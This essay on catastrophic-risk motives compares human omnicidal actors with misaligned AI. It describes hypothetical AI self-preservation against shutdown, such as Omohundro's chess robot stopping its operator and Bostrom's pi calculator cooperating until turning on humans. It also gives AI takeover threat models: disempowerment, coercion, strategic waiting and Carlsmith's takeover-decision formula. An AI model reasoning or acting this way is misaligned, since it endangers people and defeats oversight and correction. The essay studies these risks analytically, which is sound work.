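# Destruction as an end or as a means: the motives of human and AI rogues

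## What it means to want destruction as an end or as a means

In writing about catastrophic risk, a rogue is a human, a group or an AI system that acts against society's rules and controls and could cause mass harm. Two rogues can do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose a man releases a lethal and very contagious virus because he wants people dead and thinks the world would be better without them. Now suppose an AI system releases the same virus to stop people who keep trying to switch it off. The AI system would have had no reason to release the virus if people had left it alone or if it could have locked them out of the building, but neither would have satisfied the man.

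Most researchers who worry about AI catastrophe are concerned about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They expect it to harm humans as a means to some other goal, not out of hatred. If they are right, such an AI would have little reason to try to kill everyone unless that were the best available way to achieve its goals, and there may well be better ways.

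### The test, and where it gets difficult

An agent has a terminal motive for an outcome if it wants that outcome for its own sake, and an instrumental motive if it wants the outcome only because it helps to bring about something else. An attacker's motive for killing is instrumental if it would not attack when it could reach its goal without killing anyone. This is true of the AI system but not of the man with the virus, because the deaths are his goal.

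Real motives can be mixed. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. A militant can likewise hate a city and want a ransom from it. The test still works here, but it shows only whether he wants destruction as an end, which he does if he attacks even after getting the ransom.

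Deaths can also be a side effect, neither an end nor a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out a standard pair of cases. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, so their deaths are a means to his goal. A tactical bomber hits a military target and foresees that civilians will die, but his plan would work just as well if they were all away that day. An AI that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would resemble the tactical bomber, because the resulting famine would not help it achieve its goal.

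Both bombers would presumably take a victory with no dead civilians if they had to give up nothing for it. An agent that regrets the harm it causes will give something up to reduce it, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept extra risk to themselves for that reason. An indifferent agent will give up nothing, so in its case the test must be read strictly, to mean that it refrains from killing only if the alternative is at least as quick and certain and takes no more resources. The argument that indifference alone is enough to kill everyone relies on how hard that condition is to meet.

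### The single-rogue problem

A person who wants everyone dead poses little threat to humanity until they have a way to kill on that scale. The single-rogue problem is the worry that where attack is much easier than defense, one destructive actor is enough to cause a catastrophe, however decent everyone else is. The best-known version of this worry is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

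The philosopher Bostrom starts from the lucky fact that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom then imagines that a bomb had required only sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have kept these "easy nukes" secret, because he would have had to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing. If the United States had banned nuclear physics, somebody would have leaked the reason, or physicists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. And nobody can confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance, and people who hold the wrong materials are executed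 on the spot.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some technology of this sort lies ahead. If technological development continues, Bostrom's statement runs, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. (That is terrible, but it is a long way short of extinction.) The default condition has three features:

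- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where states have vital security interests at stake.
- Motives vary as widely as human motives do. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom's name for these few is the apocalyptic residual.

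Bostrom thinks it plausible that no threat of punishment can deter more than one person in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. How many of them it would take to destroy civilization depends on the weapon. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would likely have used them.

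Bostrom expects making people nicer to reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many destructive people a new technology would require to cause a catastrophe, and he spreads the possibilities evenly over several orders of magnitude, so a requirement of one person may be about as likely as ten or a hundred. Halving the number of destructive people shifts it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the requirements that the original number would have met span three to six orders of magnitude, the risk falls by 5 to 10 percent, which is roughly Bostrom's own estimate.

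Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the name Friendly World Hypothesis for the opposite view, that we are extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make our own end nearly inevitable. He adds that physics alone does not determine which hypothesis is true. Whether a given pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can make, so the balance between attack and defense can change with the state of the world.

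### Who is in the residual

The people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" have a mixture of motives, and not all of them want destruction as an end. He mentions ideological hatred, nihilistic destructiveness, revenge, extortion, delusion or mental illness, and a wish to see what would happen.

The test above gives different results for these cases. The nihilist would attack no matter what anyone offered. The extortionist wants money or concessions and has good reason to stop once he gets them. He also fits Bostrom's definition poorly, since someone who plans to collect a ransom does not intend to sacrifice much himself. A deluded person may kill because he falsely believes it will save the victims' souls, which makes the killing a means. In the easy nukes scenario, civilization collapses because several hundred people each destroy a city for their own reasons, without coordinating, and none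 of them needs to want that collapse. So the residual is a larger and more varied group than omnicidal agents, who want all or almost all humans dead.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, complains that Bostrom pays little attention to who belongs to the "residual". He points out that its membership is not fixed and proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of its members. This is still a hypothesis, since his main illustration is a fictional astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The complaint is fair, because whether bargaining, deterrence or better information would stop an attacker depends on the attacker's motive, and the "residual" groups together people who would respond differently to these measures.

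A misaligned AI does not fit neatly into the residual either. Bostrom defined the default condition by a "recognizably human" spread of motives, and he has a separate category for dangers that come from incentives. In his example of such a danger, a nuclear first strike is safe for whoever launches it, so fear of being the victim could lead ordinary governments to attack even if none of them had an unusual love of destruction. An AI that attacked humans to stop them from shutting it down would have strange goals, but its reason for attacking would be much like that of the government that strikes first.

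### Why very different goals lead to power

Nobody knows what a future misaligned AI would want. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even one as pointless as counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Under this view, which he called the orthogonality thesis, we can't infer that a machine must be benevolent or malicious because it is very intelligent.

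Some things are useful for almost any goal, so one can predict some of what an agent has reason to do without knowing its goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. His example, which he used again in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that cares only about winning chess games against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently. Extra computing power and money for chess tutors would help it win, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It even has a reason to resist a programmer who wants it to care about checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

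Very little of this depends on chess. A robot that wanted to calculate the digits of pi would also have a use for survival, resources and freedom from interference. A modest goal does not necessarily remove these incentives. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use more resources to count them again and again, and it has no reason to stop if using those resources has no downside for it.

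Killing is not on the list of convergent goals. In Omohundro's account, an AI that lacks resources will have reason to take them from others "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Murder is only one of these methods, and the robot would choose it when it works best. The example is alarming because a goal that mentions only chess gives no negative weight to killing. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described this as not particularly caring whom you hurt. Bostrom writes that an AI with the goal of calculating pi may cooperate with humans for as long as that yields more digits, but would turn on them at once if destroying the species yielded more. He also warns that convergence lets us predict an agent's intermediate goals but not the specific actions it will take to reach them.

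Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the instrumental convergence argument into claims of increasing strength: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The weaker claims can be true without the stronger ones. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI with several values might hold back from seizing power in the same way.

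That is a good objection to arguing straight from "power is useful" to catastrophe. It is weaker against the chess robot, which has no other values to hold it back. The dispute is about whether a future AI would resemble that robot or have other values that restrain it. Thorstad points out that language models, unlike simple game-playing agents, show a good grasp of morality, and that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power. But the point matters here even if some AI will seek power, because a small aversion to killing might not keep an AI from taking over but could determine which of two methods it used.

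Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that maximizes expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events. He draws the agent's final goals at random to test the idea of instrumental convergence, that most such goals favor the branches with more power. He finds some truth in the idea on several definitions of power, but he also proves that in many situations it is impossible to tell which option carries more power without knowing the agent's final goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the situation that worries people about rogue AI. But ruling over humans and exterminating them might both bring nearly absolute power, and Tarsney mentions enslaving humans and wiping them out side by side as ways an AI might ensure that they never threaten it. Instrumental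 convergence therefore gives a reason to expect one of these outcomes without indicating which.

### Four courses open to a rogue AI

An AI that wants power as a means to another goal could seek it in several ways, four of which matter most for the comparison with human omnicide.

- Disempowerment: humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not anyone kills them. The usual route is a takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power.
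- Coercion: the AI gets people to comply by threatening harm. This needs living people who can do what it demands.
- Waiting: the AI makes no open move for now. It may go on cooperating while its position improves, like Bostrom's pi calculator before the situation changes.
- An extinction-level attack: the AI attempts something that could kill all or almost all humans, such as the release of the virus in the opening example.

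An agent can come to want harm as an end because wanting it helps the agent coerce others. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent in a conflict may gain by adding a desire for retribution to its own goals, even retribution that sets back its other goals, and letting its opponents see the change. Its threats are then credible because it wants to carry them out.

One of these four can lead to another. For example, an AI might wait for years, then threaten to release a pathogen if a government shuts down its data centers, use the concessions to take over, and only then decide what to do with several billion people who no longer have any say. Disempowerment and extinction overlap, because extinction also ends humans' control over their future, but people who contrast the two normally mean disempowerment that leaves most humans alive. The claim that an AI would prefer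 disempowerment to extinction can therefore be about its first move or about the final outcome, and an argument for one version may not support the other.

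## The view that humans who want destruction are the greater danger

The case for fearing humans more than machines begins with the size of the human population. The terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. Depression or trauma might lead some to attempt a murder-suicide on a planetary scale. Others might have delusions that order them to end the world, or hold private beliefs that seem mad to outsiders but are internally consistent. The argument relies only on there being a great many people who vary enormously, so it doesn't require predicting which of them will want this.

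Such people are also very hard to stop by anything short of force. A government can pay a kidnapper or threaten a hostile state with retaliation, because both want things they could lose in a fight. A man who wants everyone dead, himself included, has no use for money and loses nothing he values if somebody kills him. He won't settle for a partial result either, because he counts every survivor as a failure. A misaligned AI with an instrumental motive is easier to deal with, at least in theory. Someone might offer it an easier way to get what it wants than attacking, or make an attack too risky for its other plans.

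On this view, the worst danger comes from the few people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" who want to kill everyone. That follows only if they really want destruction for its own sake and can get a sufficiently powerful weapon, and there is reason to doubt both.

### Torres's two worlds and the people who might destroy them

Research on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, has mostly studied weapons and neglected the people who might use them. The philosopher Émile Torres illustrates this mistake in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) with a thought experiment about two worlds. World A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy it, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can get it. World B would seem safer if we considered only the weapons and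 how many people can get them, but its inhabitants are psychopaths, while those of world A are pacifists.

The two worlds suggest that danger comes from an agent and a tool together. That seems right, but no real population consists entirely of pacifists or of psychopaths. Bostrom considered a change that someone might conceivably achieve, halving the number of destructive people, and expected little benefit from it. His example makes working on motives look much less rewarding than the two worlds do.

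Torres also calculates the risk of accidents. Suppose that Earth has ten billion people and 500 of them each have a button that would destroy everything. If each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 percent. The same calculation applies to people who might press the button on purpose, so a very small number of them could be enough. But Torres uses it to argue that error could be an even greater threat than terror, and far more people are capable of making a mistake than of wanting everyone dead.

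Deliberate extinction takes an unusual person. As Torres sets out in *Agential Risks* (2016), the agent must place no value on surviving the catastrophe and must also want every other human to die. This excludes most terrorists and nearly all governments. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland to join the Irish Republic, which would have been pointless with nobody living there. Torres sorts the agents who might still cause extinction, or at least ruin civilization for good, into five categories:

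- Idiosyncratic actors have grievances of their own. Torres's examples include the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school shooting in 1999 and Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who armored a bulldozer in 2004 and knocked down buildings in his town after a zoning dispute. (Heemeyer's sympathizers say he took care to hurt nobody.)
- Ecoterrorists want to protect the rest of life from humanity. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building and demanded, among other things, that people stop having babies.
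- Religious terrorists may care more about the next life than this one. The most worrying believe that they are fighting the final battle of history.
- Rogue states want territory and subjects, so they are more likely to impose a permanent tyranny than to kill everyone.
- A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is an agent in its own right. Torres thinks it would more likely destroy humanity for being in the way than out of malevolence.

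Torres considers the idiosyncratic actors especially worrying because they are arguably the most numerous. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button if they had extended their hatred from their schoolmates to the whole world. That condition is very demanding, because many people have wanted to kill their classmates or colleagues without showing any interest in the death of strangers on another continent.

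Torres agrees with the experts who regard superintelligence as the greatest long-term threat to human survival, but complains that they have neglected the people who might also threaten it. One can accept that complaint and still think AI is more dangerous.

One weakness of the typology is that people with the same motive can want quite different outcomes. A later paper, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023), addresses this by distinguishing four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Among radical environmentalists, for example, only those who want to be rid of humans, not just factories, are omnicidal agents.

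### Three ideologies that could hold a group together

Kallenborn and Ackerman find some comfort in how hard it would be to destroy the world. It would currently be much harder for an individual than for a group, and members of a group normally have to share a motive. People join ordinary terrorist organizations because a brother or a lover belongs, or because they want excitement, but few would accept the death of the whole world for such reasons. The group therefore needs an ideology, and only a few ideologies could lead people to accept that outcome. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider three of them the most plausible.

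They call the first cathartic utopianism, the belief that someone must destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can begin. It occurs in extreme versions of most major religions and in various cults. Many believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others expect all physical life to end but something immortal to remain. Only those who think they must start the catastrophe themselves are dangerous. The many others simply wait for it. Nearly a third of 1,409 Americans in a national survey said that the world would end within their lifetime, according to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a University of British Columbia article about the research.

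Extreme environmentalism here means the belief that humanity, or at least its civilization, must end so that other species can flourish. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if he could press a button that would cause millions of people to die.

Strong negative utilitarianism is a moral theory that aims to minimize suffering, rather than to maximize happiness as ordinary utilitarianism does. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that the theory seems to require someone to kill everybody, because people who do not exist cannot suffer. He called this person the "benevolent world-exploder". Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that they knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the theory.

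All three ideologies treat death as a means to another goal. The utopian would presumably accept a perfect world that arrived peacefully, and the environmentalist might be content if all humans moved to another planet. Smart's world-exploder would not use the weapon if someone abolished suffering.

But nobody can offer them these things. Bargaining with an attacker who wants destruction as a means is possible only when there is another way to reach his goal. When there isn't, he will act much as he would if he wanted the deaths for their own sake. So the strongest case for fearing such people still holds if their motives are instrumental, provided that their goals require everyone's death.

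### What the known cases wanted

Most of the people and groups in the literature did not need everyone to die. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, is the usual example of a group that wanted to end the world. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to bring on the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After failing to win election to Japan's parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for making earthquakes. On March 20, 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Aum wanted the attack to help start a world war, which it expected some people to survive. Torres cites its teaching that the survivors would be those with "great karma" and those under the cult's protection.

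RISE, a radical environmental group, had a more explicit plan for afterwards. It wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. As Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, this limited it to weapons that would leave the Earth habitable, because its members would have to live and raise children there.

Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber for his mail bombs, wanted less than that. He called for a revolution against the industrial system, with or without violence, and accepted that it might take decades. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that ended technological civilization, but that any deaths would have been a side effect. Under the doctrine of double effect, he would have resembled the tactical bomber, though one prepared to accept an enormous number of civilian deaths.

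The Gaia Liberation Front comes closer to omnicide. Its manifesto describes humans as an alien species and a cancer, and says the planet must be rid of them, with no chosen few left to repopulate it. Yet the group wanted to protect the rest of life on Earth, so it too needed weapons that would spare something, in this case every other species. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss the manifesto but mention no attack by the group.

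The most recent case is also the hardest to classify. On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He destroyed the building and injured others, but killed only himself. In the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, US prosecutors attributed the attack to a "pro-mortalist" and anti-natalist ideology, which holds that nobody should be born without consenting and that it is best not to exist. According to the FBI, as relayed by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Bartkus wrote that having children only exposes more people to suffering and death. He also had a personal grievance, and Wikipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* quotes him as being angry that he existed at all.

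Bartkus's reasoning was close to that of the world-exploder, a figure found only in philosophy papers when Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote. It included no hope of a new Eden or of chosen survivors. But bombing a fertility clinic fits a wish to stop births better than a wish to kill everyone already alive, and nothing in the official account suggests that he tried to get a weapon capable of killing everyone.

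Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, of Washington state, sent the Palm Springs bomber explosive materials and shared his views. The two had met in online anti-natalist forums and bonded over a "shared belief that people shouldn't exist", according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). Park died three weeks after his arrest, so the charge never went to trial.

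What an attacker wants to preserve therefore has a large effect on which weapons he can use. Torres suggests that someone like Kaczynski would avoid a weapon that destroyed the natural environment, and would prefer one that killed many people and wrecked the global economy. A negative utilitarian would have to avoid a weapon that left too many survivors. A plague that killed half of humanity would leave the other half sick, bereaved and hungry, which by his own standards could be worse than doing nothing. He therefore has fewer weapons to choose from than an attacker who would accept survivors. Torres expects him to want a weapon with all-or-nothing effects, and names self-replicating nanorobots, which nobody has built.

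People who want a new world have something to lose, so they might respond to evidence that nobody would survive to enjoy it. Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else, the combination needed for extinction. Aum wanted a war in which its followers would be saved. Thirty-nine members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult that expected to board a spacecraft after death, killed themselves in 1997 but left everyone else alone.

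### How common destructive wishes are

Famous cases are poor evidence of how many other people have similar wishes. The best survey evidence is about a milder attitude called the need for chaos, which Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define as a wish to tear down the existing order so that something new can start. In eight surveys in the United States, they asked a total of 10,921 people how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Most people did not agree. In the survey of 1,004 adults used to develop the scale, the average score was 0.17 out of a possible 1.

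High scorers tend to seek dominance over others and feel marginalized by society. Petersen and colleagues interpret chaos as a strategy such people use to try to gain status. If that is right, a typical chaos-seeker would be a poor recruit for a group that wants to kill everyone, because status requires other people.

Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, looked for different types of chaos-seeker among 12,250 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They used a statistical method that groups respondents by their pattern of answers. Between 60 and 70 percent in each country rejected nearly everything. A group whom the researchers call Rebuilders, 8 to 13 percent, had some sympathy for tearing down institutions but little taste for destruction without a purpose. A High Chaos group agreed with all of it. It made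 up 3 percent of the British sample, 5 percent of the American, 8 percent of the Australian and 10 percent of the Canadian. The average answers of the two groups, where 1 means strong disagreement and 7 strong agreement, show how much they differ:

| Statement, shortened | Rebuilders | High Chaos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We need to tear down our social institutions and start over | 4.34 | 5.69 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 3.90 | 6.11 |
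| I fantasize about a disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again | 3.48 | 6.09 |
| I get a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries | 2.06 | 6.05 |
| Sometimes I feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.29 | 6.57 |

This looks like the distinction between destruction as a means and destruction as an end, and 3 percent of adults would be well over a million people in Britain alone. But the figure may be too high. All the statements point the same way, so somebody who agrees with whatever a survey puts in front of him would land in the High Chaos group. Petersen and colleagues tested for this by adding statements that pointed the other way, and the overall distribution of scores hardly changed. That makes this problem less likely, but it can't exclude people who answer as a joke. Arceneaux and colleagues set aside another group, the 15 to 21 percent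 who answered near the middle of every scale, partly because many of its British and American members admitted to not taking surveys seriously.

A bigger problem is that none of the survey items is about wanting everyone to die. The closest is the fantasy about a natural disaster, which leaves a small group alive to start again, much as RISE intended. In a 2025 YouGov survey of 1,600 Americans, described in Asia Times, fewer than 20 percent agreed with that statement even somewhat. Agreeing with it is also very different from being willing to cause a disaster. The surveys put an upper limit on the share of people with omnicidal intent, and the true share could be thousands of times smaller.

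Other surveys ask about cruelty. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on harmful personality traits, cites a study of more than 37,000 people in which over 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to suffer too. About 3 percent of those who had taken tests on a website about such traits gave sets of answers that the essay's authors would find concerning in somebody with influence over advanced AI. (People who seek out a test of their own dark side may not be typical.)

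*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Some respondents said that we should create hell if it did not exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Those who gave all three answers made up 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If they meant what they said, they want harm as an end. But people who want their enemies to suffer forever have to keep them alive, and presumably want their friends to live too.

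The historical record supports the same conclusion. The same essay attributes about 174 million deaths since 1800, or 69 percent of all deaths from mass violence, to actors with fanatical ideologies. The Nazis and the other movements on its list killed to get rid of their enemies and expected their own side to inherit the world. These deaths are a strong reason to fear human ideologues, but they are not evidence that many of them would want humanity to end.

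The number of omnicidal people may also change over time. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to produce more ecoterrorists and more apocalyptic movements, since such movements tend to arise in societies under severe stress. If totalitarian rule creates destructive people, as Ćirković suggests, a count made today might also be too low for a worse future.

### Why so few attacks have killed anyone

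People who want mass death have so far killed few people with biology, the technology that worries researchers most. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, a 2026 article drawing on interviews with biosecurity professionals, Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

Part of Olvera's explanation is that biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a contagious disease spreads or whom it reaches, and he can't easily protect his own people without giving himself away. For almost any practical objective, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. This is reassuring about ordinary terrorists but much less so about omnicidal ones, since a man who wants everyone dead has no side to protect and doesn't mind if a disease gets out of control.

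The other part of the explanation, that such weapons are hard to make, applies to everybody. Two experts gave Olvera very different estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genomes of viruses. Matt Sharkey of the research organization RAND began with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students, then narrowed them to 6,000 to 10,000 by allowing for skills, equipment and the ability to work out the method. Including the private sector could multiply that by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, began with at least 400,000 people but made stricter deductions and ended up with 40 to 70, partly because he thought few could work unsupervised for long enough. They disagreed mainly about how hard one step is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night.

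Combining these figures with guesses about motive shows how little anybody knows. If one person in a million is beyond deterrence, as Bostrom finds plausible, even a pool of 30,000 capable people would contain 0.03 of them on average. If the 5 percent of Americans in the High Chaos group were all potential attackers, the same pool would contain 1,500, and Montague's pool would contain two or three. The second assumption is surely far too high. Trained biologists may also be less likely than the general public to want destruction, because a laboratory career could put off unstable people, or more likely, because someone determined to kill everyone might take up such a career for that purpose.

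Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization, at least in the near to medium term. They think a direct attack would take far more expertise and resources than a typical terrorist organization, or even a state-backed one, would have. The easier routes they consider depend heavily on luck. A sympathizer inside a space agency might need only modest skill to sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid, but the sabotage would be catastrophic only if a large asteroid were heading for Earth. A terrorist who tried to provoke a nuclear war between states would depend on frightened leaders reacting as he hoped.

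Kaufman, in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, thinks the past is a poor guide to future attacks. He accepts that the worst biological attack by an individual or small group killed only five people, but he still expects a future in which one could kill everyone, because technology keeps reducing the knowledge, talent, motivation and resources that an attacker needs. Easier attacks would change who attacks as well as how many try. A project that demands years of work from a skilled team selects for patient people with workable goals, few of whom want the world to end. As the project gets easier, people whom the difficulty used to keep out can attempt it. Kallenborn and Ackerman also say that advancing technology could lower the barriers considerably, so they and Kaufman disagree largely about how long their estimate will remain true.

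### Whether AI could take the place of accomplices

Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about shared ideology depends on an attacker needing other people. Recruits bring knowledge and labor, but they have to be convinced that everyone should die, and any one of them may lose his nerve or go to the police. An attacker could get some of the same help from an AI system without having to convince anyone. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, considers a future "AI Ops Coach" that could help an attacker plan and carry out a complex operation while avoiding detection. With such a coach, someone who cannot persuade others to help him end the world could get further alone than he can now.

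Olvera is less worried because, in her account, AI makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier as well as some steps toward a biological weapon, so it does not yet much change which weapon an attacker would choose. This argument has the same gap as the one about bad weapons, because easier bombs are no substitute for a biological weapon if the attacker wants to kill eight billion people. Her stronger point is that laboratory work requires practical skill that written instructions can't fully teach, though she adds that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the skill needed.

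The Palm Springs bombing shows that AI can replace an accomplice's help with research without replacing help with materials and experiments. According to the Justice Department, records from an AI chat application indicate that Bartkus used it to research explosives. If the allegations are right, he still got large quantities of material from Park, who stayed at his home for two weeks while the two ran experiments in the garage. The internet had also made it easier to find an accomplice. Kallenborn and Ackerman are right that few people would join such a cause, but an online forum can connect two who live in different states.

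So AI help probably weakens their point. The extent depends on how much of the work still requires people and on whether the AI will cooperate. A system that refuses to help with mass killing, or whose developer notices and reports the request, provides some of the protection that a reluctant accomplice would have provided.

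## The view that a power-seeking AI has better options than extinction

An AI that wants power only as a means can weigh an attack on humanity against its other plans. It might take control and leave people alive, get rich by selling its work, or make a deal with the people who could switch it off. Those who hold this view think that trying to kill everyone would usually be one of its worse options, because the attempt could easily fail and might wreck much of what the AI hoped to gain. They don't claim that such an AI would be safe. Whether they are right depends on how an AI would choose among its options, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analyzed in some detail.

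### When a takeover is worth attempting

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) asks what must be true before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. Some of his conditions concern what kind of agent the AI is. It must be able to search through plans and choose between them, and this process must drive its behavior in the case at hand. A language model, for example, might write a good business plan without choosing its own words for their consequences. The AI must also stick to the plan it chooses. Finally, it must think of taking over, whereas a person fetching coffee never considers ruling the world to make sure of getting it.

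Other conditions concern the AI's goals. It has to care about causing some outcome in the world, and to care over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and bring that outcome about. Carlsmith expects AI companies to deliberately build systems that meet most of these conditions, since a system has to plan and care about results to run a company or carry out an experiment. He is less sure about the long time horizon, because many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the entire future. An AI might still develop that concern by accident in training.

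An AI could meet all these conditions and still have no good reason to attempt a takeover. It will do so only if it prefers its favorite takeover plan to the best thing it could do instead, which Carlsmith calls the best benign alternative. Five things matter:

- Satisfaction (S): how much the AI values the best benign alternative.
- Ambition (A): how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful takeover.
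- Inhibition (I): how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- The chance of success (p), as the AI estimates it.
- Failure aversion (F): how much it dislikes having tried and failed.

Carlsmith explains these in words and a diagram. If each is a number on the same scale, the AI attempts a takeover when

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Provided that A − I + F is positive, this is the same as

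p > (S + F) / (A − I + F)

The second line gives the lowest chance of success at which the AI would act. That threshold rises if the AI likes its peaceful option better, has stronger scruples or has more to lose. Carlsmith warns that an AI's attitudes may not separate this neatly, and that it may not decide strictly by expected value.

Carlsmith restated the framework in a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, and illustrated it with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has roughly even odds of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to flee abroad under a new identity, so the theft's appeal depends on how much she would value the money as a fugitive. If the hack fails, she may be no worse off, or the police may catch her. She may also have scruples about stealing, and she may like her job.

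The comparison between disempowerment and extinction depends heavily on how much the world would be worth to the AI after it took over. Carlsmith points out that someone might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom, but not want it if they could get it only by turning it into a nuclear wasteland. An AI that had to destroy the world's factories and power stations to take over would gain much less than one that captured them intact. A pathogen would leave the machines intact but kill the people who run them.

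Older arguments for AI catastrophe include little about these trade-offs. Carlsmith thinks this is because they assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is nearly certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter. If there are many routes, the AI can probably find one that its inhibitions don't cover. For example, an AI that would never kill anyone itself might still design another that would. Such an AI would then have reason to take over if it preferred ruling the world even slightly to its best alternative. In a one-paperclip version of Bostrom's example, the AI takes over the world just to be more certain that it has made its one paperclip.

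That example fails if takeover is at all risky. Suppose the AI is 99.9 percent sure that it has made its paperclip, that a successful takeover would make it completely sure, and that people will destroy the paperclip if the takeover fails. The AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9 percent.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over this easily if progress is very fast. But weaker systems will exist before it, and some may help people contain it. Those weaker systems would have to make the full comparison, with a real chance of failure and perhaps only a few routes to power.

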